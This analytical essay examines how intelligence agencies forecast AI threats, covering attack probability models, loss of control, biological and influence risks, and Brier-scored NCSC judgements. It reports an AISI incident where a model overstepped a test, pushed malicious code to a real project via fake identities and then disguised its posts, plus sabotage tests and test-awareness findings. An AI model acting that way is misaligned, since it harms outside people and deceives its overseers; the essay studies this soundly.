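METR's tasks also do not resemble most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam was criticising the extrapolations, not METR's measurements, but METR also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that models do much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

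This problem may affect hacking less than it affects office work, because a stolen password either works or it doesn't. But METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas a real target may have defenders who notice the attack and change the task halfway through.

### From a test result to a threat

Anybody who infers a threat from a capability test relies on four premises:

1. The model can carry out the attack.
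2. A hostile actor can obtain the model.
3. The actor will use it for an attack of this kind.
4. The target's defences will not stop the attack.

Zero Energy is strong evidence that the best models can carry out a complex attack. Some real incidents also support this. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as trying passwords that had already leaked, so these incidents show only that models can get into poorly protected systems.

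A hostile actor might obtain the ability by bypassing a public model's safeguards, by posing as a security professional or by waiting for an equivalent open-weight model. OpenAI's refusal rate was 91.5 per cent, so 8.5 per cent of the requests in its tests got through. If requests were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice they are not, because a jailbreak that fails once will probably fail again and the company restricts accounts that look risky. A successful request also yields only a single answer, which is far from a complete attack.

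Evidence about use has to come from intelligence and incident reports. The NCSC expects hostile states to keep the goals they already have. A median cost of $168 would deter few of them. However, by November experts had still not seen the expected rise in exploitation. Attackers may lack access to the best models, may be using AI undetected, or may be content with old methods that still work.

Defences vary widely. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes an exercise in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had testers attack an organisation's network. The organisation's security team cut off all three computers the testers had taken over, each within 20 minutes. The testers then resumed, assuming an intruder was already inside, and found other routes to important systems through badly configured accounts and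 cloud services. Because of the setup error, Zero Energy resembled only the second half of this exercise.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, which would make defences more likely to fail.

An analyst can combine the four premises by giving each a probability. Suppose the question is whether a certain ransomware gang will use a model like GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a certain hospital's network within a year. The values here are illustrative:

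0.95 (the model can do it) × 0.8 (the gang can obtain it) × 0.6 (the gang will use it) × 0.5 (the defences fail) ≈ 0.23

The chance that the attack happens and succeeds is therefore 23 per cent, even though the model is almost certainly capable of it. If further tests raised the probability that the model is capable from 0.95 to 1, the estimate would rise by only one percentage point, to 24 per cent. If the hospital halved the chance that its defences would fail, the estimate would fall to about 11 per cent. Once a model is clearly capable of an attack, more testing of its ability improves the forecast much less than better evidence about attackers and defences.

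The 0.95 is also a judgement, because the analyst has to decide how far the model's record of 12 out of 12 on the Zero Energy network carries over to a hospital's network.

### Why the probabilities are not fixed or independent

The values can change quickly. If somebody released an equally capable open-weight model, the gang could certainly obtain it, and might become more likely to use it because no company would be watching. With values of 0.95, 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of a successful attack rises to 38 per cent. If the hospital had also improved its defences so that their probability of failing was only 0.3, the chance would return to 23 per cent. A forecast can therefore stay the same while the danger from the model and the quality of the defences both change greatly.

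The multiplication is valid only if each value assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 0.6, for instance, has to be the chance that the gang uses a working model given that it has one. Analysts who estimate the values separately, perhaps in different teams, can get the wrong result because one development may affect several values.

Suppose there is an even chance that criminals start selling an easy tool built on such a model. With the tool on sale, the gang has a 0.9 chance of using AI for the attack and a 0.8 chance of getting past the defences. Without it, the chances are 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, the same as before, and multiplying them gives 0.30. But the true chance of both is

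0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.39

With the first two premises included, the chance of a successful attack is about 30 per cent, not 23. On the British yardstick, 30 per cent is "unlikely", while 23 per cent falls in the gap below that range.

Attackers also choose their targets, so a gang that scans hundreds of hospitals and attacks the weakest will face weaker defences than the average hospital's. A dramatic attack, or a warning that people believe, can reduce the risk by leading AI companies to tighten their safeguards and hospitals to fix their systems sooner.

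The answer also depends on how many attackers the question covers. Suppose ten gangs each pick a different hospital. Whether the model is capable and whether criminals can obtain it are the same for all ten, but each gang decides independently whether to use it, and each hospital's defences hold or fail independently. Each gang then has a 0.3 chance of using the model and succeeding, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

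0.95 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.74

On the same evidence, an attack on some hospital can be likely even though an attack on any one named hospital is improbable. The NCSC's November forecast of an AI-powered ransomware attack covered all of Britain's critical infrastructure, so the operator of a single hospital or power station can't read its own risk from that figure.

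## Loss of control, biological weapons and influence operations

Most of what intelligence agencies publish about AI concerns people who deliberately break into computers, such as a ransomware gang attacking a hospital. The agencies publish much less about AI systems that act against instructions, biological weapons, or influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway opinion in another country. A subject may get little public coverage because it falls outside an agency's job, because the agency can't publish what it knows, or because its usual methods don't suit the subject, and each of these causes has a different remedy.

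### What MI5 has said about loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. This can happen without the involvement of a hostile government or gang, so an analyst who starts by asking who wants to harm Britain will miss it. Every threat in the NCSC's May 2025 assessment involves a human adversary who either uses AI or attacks an AI system.

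In his annual speech in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, said the service needed to "scope out" the risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*). The Independent (2025) reported that he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, though he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". He gave no probability or date for a loss of control. A House of Lords Library briefing for members of Parliament's upper house quoted the speech and described the likelihood and impact of loss of control as uncertain.

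His language was stronger a year later. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". In 2025 he had spoken of risks from "systems". Intelligence analysts use "actor" for a state, group or person behind a threat, though he may not have meant it in that sense.

In the same speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5, with experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the centre will produce all-source assessments. McCallum also said he was "not easy to alarm" after 30 years of judging whether threats were credible. But that experience is mostly of human threats, and by his own account nobody has experience of non-human ones.

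He wants the centre to give government "a single version of the truth", so that departments don't offer competing views. This would help a minister who has to decide quickly. But experts disagree widely about loss of control, and it would be a mistake for the single version to hide real disagreement, as the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq did.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a computer used for testing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had been running a hacking challenge on simulated networks with seven AI models. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some of the models went beyond the simulated networks and acted against real people and organisations.

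In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

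| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

By the definition above, this was only partly a loss of control. The models acted against AISI's intentions, but staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. However, the behaviour had begun on 25 July and continued for three days before anyone knew about it.

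The maintainer in the AISI incident could not have told that a British government institute was running the attacker. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used free software package, after a series of apparently fake accounts had pressed its maintainer to accept help. Many security researchers suspected a state. An analyst who saw the AISI incident only from the outside might well have suspected one too, and would have looked for a sponsor with a motive. AISI had supplied the task, the computers and the internet access, but did not intend to attack anybody.

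### Whether the model had an intent

AISI's staff had the model's written reasoning and could run the scenario again, whereas investigators of a human attack would rarely have more than a few intercepted messages about its purpose. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes reruns in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

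If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. In some replays, AISI (2026) told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. This is good evidence against an innocent mistake, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that suspects it is being tested has reason to doubt what the testers tell it.

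Nothing suggests that the model aimed to cause harm, and AISI concluded that it acted to complete the task. Human attackers can be similar in this respect, since a ransomware gang wants money and treats the damage to a hospital as a means of getting it. A bigger difference is that a gang will look for another victim after a failure, whereas the model's goal came from AISI and should have ended with the run. Even this distinction was not clear-cut, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

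The model was a threat to the maintainer during the tests because it had some capability, a goal that led it to attack, and an opportunity that AISI had provided. The usual definition of a threat can cover this case if analysts replace intent with propensity, meaning how often a system takes harmful actions under given conditions.

### Measuring propensity

A model's propensity to take unsanctioned actions can be estimated by experiment, unlike a foreign government's intentions. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If the runs had been independent, the true rate under those conditions would probably lie between about 11 and 35 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than that because some agents used what others had left behind.

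The figure also cannot be applied to ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the safeguards that protect the company's general-release models. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI suspects that giving models near-impossible tasks makes them more likely to break rules, but Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge.

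An analyst who wanted to forecast incidents in ordinary use could borrow a method from accident research:

expected incidents = N × p × (1 − s)

where N is the number of tasks that AI agents carry out, p is the chance that an agent attempts something harmful in one task, and s is the share of attempts that safeguards stop. Suppose that agents carry out 100 million tasks a day, that p is one in ten million and that safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts. The result is one incident a day, from a propensity so low that hardly any test would detect it. To be 95 per cent sure that p was no higher than one in ten million, testers would need about 30 million runs without a harmful attempt. Analysts therefore need reports of incidents from ordinary use as well as tests, and those depend on companies noticing and disclosing them. On the day of McCallum's 2026 speech, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents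 might come to light, Constantin reports.

Test results also cover only the behaviour that testers look for. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. This finding gives little reassurance that the models would not attack strangers' software.

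Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, the danger in ordinary use has probably fallen, but if awareness does, the danger may be unchanged. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

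Intelligence agencies' methods explain their thin coverage of loss of control better than secrecy does. The agencies have long experience in judging what people intend, but much less in estimating how often a machine will misbehave across millions of tasks. Secrecy explains little, because AISI published a detailed and embarrassing account of the incident one week after discovering it.

### Biological weapons

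McCallum's greatest concern about the misuse of AI is that terrorists could develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) adds that he did not think this had happened yet. He worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments failed to put effective guardrails around AI. "May" is not a yardstick term, and he gave no timeframe.

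He also revealed that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This is evidence that some terrorists want to use AI, but he did not say that any of the cases involved biological weapons.

The US Department of Homeland Security was similarly unspecific in a 2024 report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It warned that weaknesses in security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make both deliberate and accidental dangerous research outcomes more likely.

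Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, disagrees with McCallum's emphasis on unsophisticated attackers. In comments to the Guardian that Constantin quotes, she argued that well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". Attackers still need practical know-how, materials, equipment and a means of delivery. The case of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo supports her argument. In the early 1990s it had trained scientists and money, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it killed people with a chemical weapon instead.

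### Company ratings and human trials

AI companies rate their models for biological risk before release. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards (ASL-3), and in July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology. Anthropic could not rule out that its model could help a novice cause a disaster, and OpenAI described its rating as a precaution. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could provide such help.

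Companies therefore withhold a high rating only when they have evidence that a model is safe enough, whereas an intelligence analyst needs evidence that an attack is likely before calling it "likely". So a company's "High" rating can be consistent with MI5's view that nobody has yet used AI to make a biological weapon.

Companies and researchers also run uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had a version of the model without safeguards scored 63 per cent. A high score does not show that a participant could carry out the plan.

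*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of practical skill. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and asked them to carry out five laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. They registered their plan in advance and judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

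So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect. A rough calculation from these counts puts the difference between 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 6 in favour of the AI group. A 6-point gain with AI would nearly double the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

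Together the trials suggest that in 2025 AI helped novices much more with planning than with laboratory work. This fits Lentzos's point about practical barriers, but neither trial tested her claim that experts gain more. Models in late 2026 are also far more capable than those used in the trials, so McCallum's worry about novices could become justified even if both results were correct.

Restrictions on access also affect the danger. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight AI models that work with proteins. It found that removing dangerous material from their training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training by whoever downloads the model might undo it. It also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools would offer less protection.

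### Why a "remote chance" tells readers so little

Agencies have a better reason for secrecy about biological weapons than about most subjects, because if they published which obstacle was stopping terrorists, the terrorists would know what to work on.

The agencies could still publish a probability, but the yardstick's lowest term, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack in a given year was 0.1 per cent and that AI raised it to 1 per cent. Analysts would correctly write "remote chance" in both cases. If such an attack would kill 100,000 people, expected deaths would have risen from 100 to 1,000 a year, but a minister reading the two assessments would see the same term.

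The agencies could solve this by stating how much they think AI has multiplied the risk, even if they kept the underlying probability secret. They would have little evidence for the estimate, because biological attacks are rare and uplift trials measure only some of the steps in an attack. They could make this clear to readers by rating their confidence in the estimate as low.

### Influence operations

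The NCSC stated openly that its 2025 assessment left out influence operations, so its readers at least know that they must look elsewhere.

The American omission is harder to justify because the Annual Threat Assessment is supposed to cover every major threat, and senior officials discussed AI and influence operations at length when they presented the 2024 edition. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told senators that Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. William Burns, then head of the CIA, described AI-generated videos meant to inspire attacks by individuals. According to Defense One, neither the 2026 edition nor the hearing on it included any meaningful mention of AI's role in disinformation or election interference.

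Scope and secrecy cannot explain this, since the agencies had published on the subject two years earlier. Defense One points out that the Trump administration and the Republican party had spent those years dismantling work against misinformation by pressing social media companies to end moderation, forcing universities to stop monitoring programmes and closing an office at the State Department. ODNI's 2025 reorganisation also moved the main work of its Foreign Malign Influence Center and its centre for counterproliferation and biosecurity into other parts of the office. Politics is therefore a plausible explanation, though analysts may also have judged that the danger had shrunk. American tradecraft standards require analysts to explain a change of judgement, but the public text contains no explanation.

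Other officials still mention the subject, mostly without figures. In an October 2025 speech, as reported by Insurance Journal (2025), McCallum listed AI-assisted election manipulation by states and propaganda by terrorists. In 2026 he added that AI could tailor propaganda to each individual. Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke more generally in a speech on 15 December 2025 about technology reshaping "trust and truth" (Metreweli, 2025). Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said in March 2026 that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

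The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) recalls a case that the Department of Homeland Security had highlighted. After the 2024 attack on a concert venue near Moscow, Islamic State supporters broadcast a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter in combat clothes. Farah Pandith, the extremism expert interviewed in the article, thought McCallum had understated the danger of recommendation algorithms that draw young people into extremist echo chambers. An analyst who counted only AI-generated videos would miss this danger, because the algorithms can also spread propaganda made without AI.

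AI companies and academics have done more to measure AI's effect. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience through its models. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 viral pieces of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in that summer's British, French and European elections, and no sign that they had changed the results. A small effect would be very hard to detect, however, because nobody knows how people would have voted without this material.

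Experiments can measure persuasion more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at AISI, tested 19 models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy. With such training, a small open-weight model could match a much larger commercial one. A government that wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need a frontier model, although it would still have to get voters to talk to the chatbot.

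## How accurate the assessments have been

Scoring a forecast requires an event that everyone would recognise if it happened, a deadline, and a probability. Nobody could score "AI will increase the threat", because nobody could say what the threat would have been without AI. A forecast that meets all three requirements is "A model that anyone can download will likely complete AISI's hardest cyber range by 31 December 2027".

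Most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, so they don't know which way their analysts tend to err, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). If the NCSC tracks the accuracy of its judgements about AI, it has not published the results.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an analyst calls a hundred events 80 per cent likely and about 80 of them happen, the analyst is well calibrated. A single forecast can't show whether an analyst is well calibrated, because an event with an 80 per cent chance fails to happen one time in five.

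A forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless. If it rains on 30 per cent of days in a city, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster gives higher probabilities on days when it rains than on days when it doesn't, which researchers call discrimination.

The Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, rewards both. Researchers can split the average over many forecasts into three parts:

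average Brier score = b(1 − b) − discrimination + calibration error

Here b is the share of events that happened. To find the other two parts, a researcher groups forecasts with the same probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between b and the share of events that happened in each group. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Larger groups count for more in both averages.

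The rain forecaster scores 0.3 × 0.7 − 0 + 0 = 0.21. Lower scores are better, so anyone in that city who scores above 0.21 has done worse than someone who forecasts "30 per cent" every day.

### How well intelligence analysts forecast

The most encouraging evidence comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in their internal drafts but left them out of the finished reports. Two experts from outside the team worked out what had happened in each case.

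The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent for 94 per cent of the forecasts. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.074, while giving every event the same average probability would have scored 0.240. Their main fault was too much caution. They would have been better calibrated if they had said 90 per cent instead of 75, and 10 per cent instead of 25. They were most cautious on the hardest questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

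The researchers could not score about 16 per cent of the unconditional forecasts, which used words such as "could" or "might" and had no number. Of those with a number, about 20 per cent had an unclear outcome, usually because the wording was imprecise. Adding the unclear cases with partial marks raised the score only to 0.090, and adding the forecasts without a number as 50 per cent forecasts raised it to 0.097. The researchers excluded conditional forecasts, so the NCSC's judgement about critical systems, which begins "Assuming a lag", would not have qualified. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. Those 2,013 were again well calibrated and too cautious.

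American results look worse. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 reports that US agencies considered high quality with an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff bet points on the same questions. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability that each report implied. The average probability assigned to the wrong answer was 41.6 per cent for the reports and 30.2 per cent for the market.

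The market had newer information, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, which was smallest for the questions posted longest after the report came out. A more serious problem is that the results partly depended on how the five readers interpreted the reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their estimates of what the report meant differed by at least 50 percentage points. They also tended to read their own opinions into the text, and those opinions were more accurate than their readings of the reports. The agencies' own forecasts may therefore have been better than 41.6 per cent suggests, although ministers would also have had to interpret the reports' wording.

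Only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Of the 24 events that the reports seemed to rate as 60 to 80 per cent likely, eight happened. Giving every event a probability of zero would have produced an average error of 18 per cent, lower than that of either the reports or the market. Such forecasts would not have warned a minister of the events that did happen, but the comparison shows how often the dangers that analysts single out do not occur.

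In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, who also worked on the study of rounded probabilities, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. He similarly found them "overwhelmingly overconfident" and especially prone to false positives. When the officials thought a statement had a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

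These officials were answering a survey, while the Canadian analysts were specialists whose managers checked their work. The NCSC's process is closer to the Canadian one, but its published wording is closer to that of the American reports, and AI changes much faster than Middle Eastern politics. The Canadian forecasts also looked ahead about a year at most. Their score of 0.074 is therefore weak evidence that British analysts can forecast AI two years ahead.

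### The January 2024 judgements

One good example is enough to confirm a claim that attackers will do something, but confirming that AI will increase attacks requires a count of the attacks that would have happened without it, which nobody has. The table shows how this affects the NCSC's main judgements of January 2024, most of which covered a two-year period that has now ended. The last row comes from the agency's uplift table.

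| Judgement | Term | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certainly | Impossible to score | No count of attacks without AI |
| The threat will come from better versions of existing techniques | None | Borne out | Most successful attacks still use familiar methods |
| AI will improve reconnaissance and social engineering | Almost certainly | Borne out | Attackers automated whole phishing campaigns |
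| Sophisticated uses will need good training data, expertise and resources | Highly likely | Partly contradicted | Attackers used ready-made models |
| More advanced uses will arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out | No public case before 2025 |
| Faster analysis of stolen data will make attacks on the UK more damaging | Almost certainly | Impossible to score | No public figures on British victims |
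| Easier access for novices will add to the ransomware threat | Likely | Borne out, loosely | AI-aided extortion of 17 organisations, but with no proof that the criminal was a novice |
| Trade in AI tools will improve attackers' abilities | Almost certainly | Impossible to score | "2025 and beyond" never ends |
| AI will give states minimal help with lateral movement | None | Contradicted | Claude tested stolen passwords across victims' networks in 2025 |

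The evidence on phishing comes from the NCSC's 2025 review, as summarised by Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. Both contradictions rest largely on Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. The analysts were right that sophisticated attacks would need expertise, since people had to build the framework that directed Claude. But the hackers did not need a private collection of malware to train a model, because they could use a model that a company had already trained. The verdict on lateral movement depends on counting speed as help, since skilled state hackers could already do this work by hand.

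The analysts had assumed there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI". They defined the term loosely enough that they could argue the models of 2025 were such a breakthrough, which would void the forecasts, but they have not argued this publicly.

### The May 2025 judgements

The NCSC's second assessment is harder to score because the period it covers has not ended. The table includes the more specific forecasts from the assessment's body as well as its key judgements.

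| Judgement | Term | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of hacking more effective | Almost certainly | Borne out | Attackers have automated more of the work |
| Threats will grow in frequency and intensity | Almost certainly | Impossible to score | No count isolates AI's effect |
| A divide will open between systems that keep pace and those that don't | Almost certainly | Impossible to score | "Keeping pace" has no definition |
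| Critical systems will become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Impossible to score | No measure of lag or vulnerability |
| Keeping pace with frontier AI will be critical for a decade | Almost certainly | Still open | Runs to about 2035 |
| The spread of AI tools will widen access to them | Highly likely | Borne out | Criminals as well as states have used AI agents |
| New AI systems and poor security will give attackers more opportunities | Almost certainly | Impossible to score | Nearly true by definition |
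| Most groups will use or adapt available models | Almost certain | Borne out | Most known cases involve such models |
| Finding and exploiting flaws will be the most important development | Highly likely | Borne out so far | Models have found thousands of serious flaws |
| Attacks on unpatched systems will increase | Almost certainly | Still open | No matching rise by November 2026 |
| The time from disclosure to exploitation will shrink further | Almost certainly | Still open | Security companies could measure it |
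| Skilled attackers will get better at finding zero-days | Highly likely | Borne out | Google reported one probable case |
| Skilled attackers will automate evasion and work at larger scale | Highly likely | Borne out | Russian hackers had AI rewrite their malware |
| Somebody will develop fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | Depends on the definition | AISI's test did not involve a real victim |
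| Companies selling hacking tools will add AI | Almost certainly | Still open | Little public evidence |
| Criminal use of AI will increase | Highly likely | Borne out | The NCSC saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks |
| Skilled criminals will sell ways round AI safeguards | Highly likely | Still open | Little public evidence |
| Attackers will exploit weaknesses in AI systems | Almost certainly | Borne out | Attackers took over cloud-based models, some perhaps before the forecast |
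| Technical surprise | Likely | Borne out | AISI expected its hardest range to last much longer |

Across both tables, 13 of the 28 judgements are borne out, two are wholly or partly contradicted, seven are impossible to score, five are still open and one depends on its definition. This record is favourable to the NCSC but weak evidence of skill, because nine of the 13 successes had a stated probability of at least 80 per cent and several would have surprised no specialist. An analyst whose "almost certain" forecasts came true only 80 per cent of the time would still have about an 11 per cent chance of getting ten independent ones all right.

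Counting results before the forecast period ends also makes the agency look more accurate than it is, because a forecast that something will happen can come true early but can't fail until the period ends.

Some of the evidence also comes from the agency that made the forecast. When the NCSC (2024) said criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, it was repeating its own January forecast, so the statement isn't independent confirmation. The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks has the same weakness.

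The agency's best forecast was about software flaws. The agency had expected in 2024 that AI would help mainly with phishing, but it revised that view and singled out one of several plausible developments. New Zealand's NCSC later reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. If the forecast is judged correct, a probability of 0.85, the middle of "highly likely", scores (1 − 0.85)², or about 0.02. However, the analysts had described the flaws as a way for attackers to get into systems, and there is much more evidence that AI finds flaws than that attackers exploit them.

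### Fully automated attacks, "unlikely to 2027"

The analysts wrote that the "development" of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was "unlikely to 2027". The middle of the yardstick's range for "unlikely" is 30 per cent. A forecast of 0.30 scores

(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens

(0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not

Answering 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25. The forecast will score clearly better or clearly worse than that, depending on at least four choices about what the sentence means.

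The assessment's accuracy depends partly on whether success on a simulated network counts. Two models completed AISI's hardest cyber range without human help. The word "development" suggests that building the ability is enough, wherever it is demonstrated. But the assessment is about threats, and its next sentence is about what "skilled cyber actors" will need to do, so the analysts probably had real attackers in mind.

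The term "end-to-end" is also difficult to apply. The models in AISI's test started with a connection to the target's network and finished when they recovered an administrator's password hash. They did not choose a victim or steal or destroy anything, so a strict reader could say they automated only the middle of an attack.

"Advanced" could describe the attacker, the methods or the target. AISI's models did original research on a hardened network, which most people would call advanced, but the attack was simulated and nobody was defending the network. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies got into real systems during security tests, mostly with basic methods such as leaked passwords. The public record contains no clear case of an automated attack that was both advanced and real.

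The end date is also unclear. "To 2027" could mean until the start of 2027, which is less than four weeks away, or until the end of that year. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* reported the judgement as unlikely "before 2027", but also described the assessment as covering the next two years, which would end in May 2027. The NCSC's newer forecast of an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure "by 2028" has the same ambiguity. The Straits Times took "by 2028" to mean within two years of November 2026, but on a strict reading the period ends after 14 months.

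| What counts as the event | Nearest public example | Score for 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into a hardened network without help, real or simulated | AISI's hardest range, December 2026 | 0.49 |
| A model gets into any real system without a person directing it | Security tests in summer 2026 | 0.49 |
| A hostile group carries out a fully automated advanced attack on a real victim before 2027 | None | 0.09 if nothing emerges |
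| The same, by the end of 2027 | None | Still open |

The judgement best fits the rest of the document when read as a forecast about real attacks, and it is not yet clear whether that forecast is right. It looks wrong if read as a forecast of what the technology could do. AISI's result also contradicts the analysts' statement that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", at least for one realistic network. A company that read that statement in 2025 and assumed every serious intrusion would need a skilled person's time until 2027 was relying on a limit that no longer held by December 2026.

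Even a score of 0.49 would not show that 30 per cent was a bad estimate, because three in ten events given that probability should happen. Suppose a rival analyst had put the chance at 70 per cent, and a minister trusted the two estimates equally. If the event happened, the minister should then think there was a 70 per cent chance that the rival's estimate was right and a 30 per cent chance that the NCSC's was.

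We may never know how accurate the assessments have been about real attacks. Investigators can seldom tell from a victim's records how much of an intrusion AI carried out, so a fully automated attack could already have happened unrecognised. A forecast that such attacks are unlikely can therefore look more accurate than it is.

### Flaws found without a matching rise in attacks

The NCSC may also have overestimated how quickly better tools would lead to more attacks. In May 2025 it wrote that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws, "increasing the volume of attacks" on systems without the latest fixes. In November 2026, Martin reported, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws.

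If that increase does not happen, the forecast's Brier score will be at least 0.95², or about 0.90, which is as much as ten correct "unlikely" forecasts would score combined. Because confident mistakes score so badly, this judgement could affect the agency's record more than the one about full automation.

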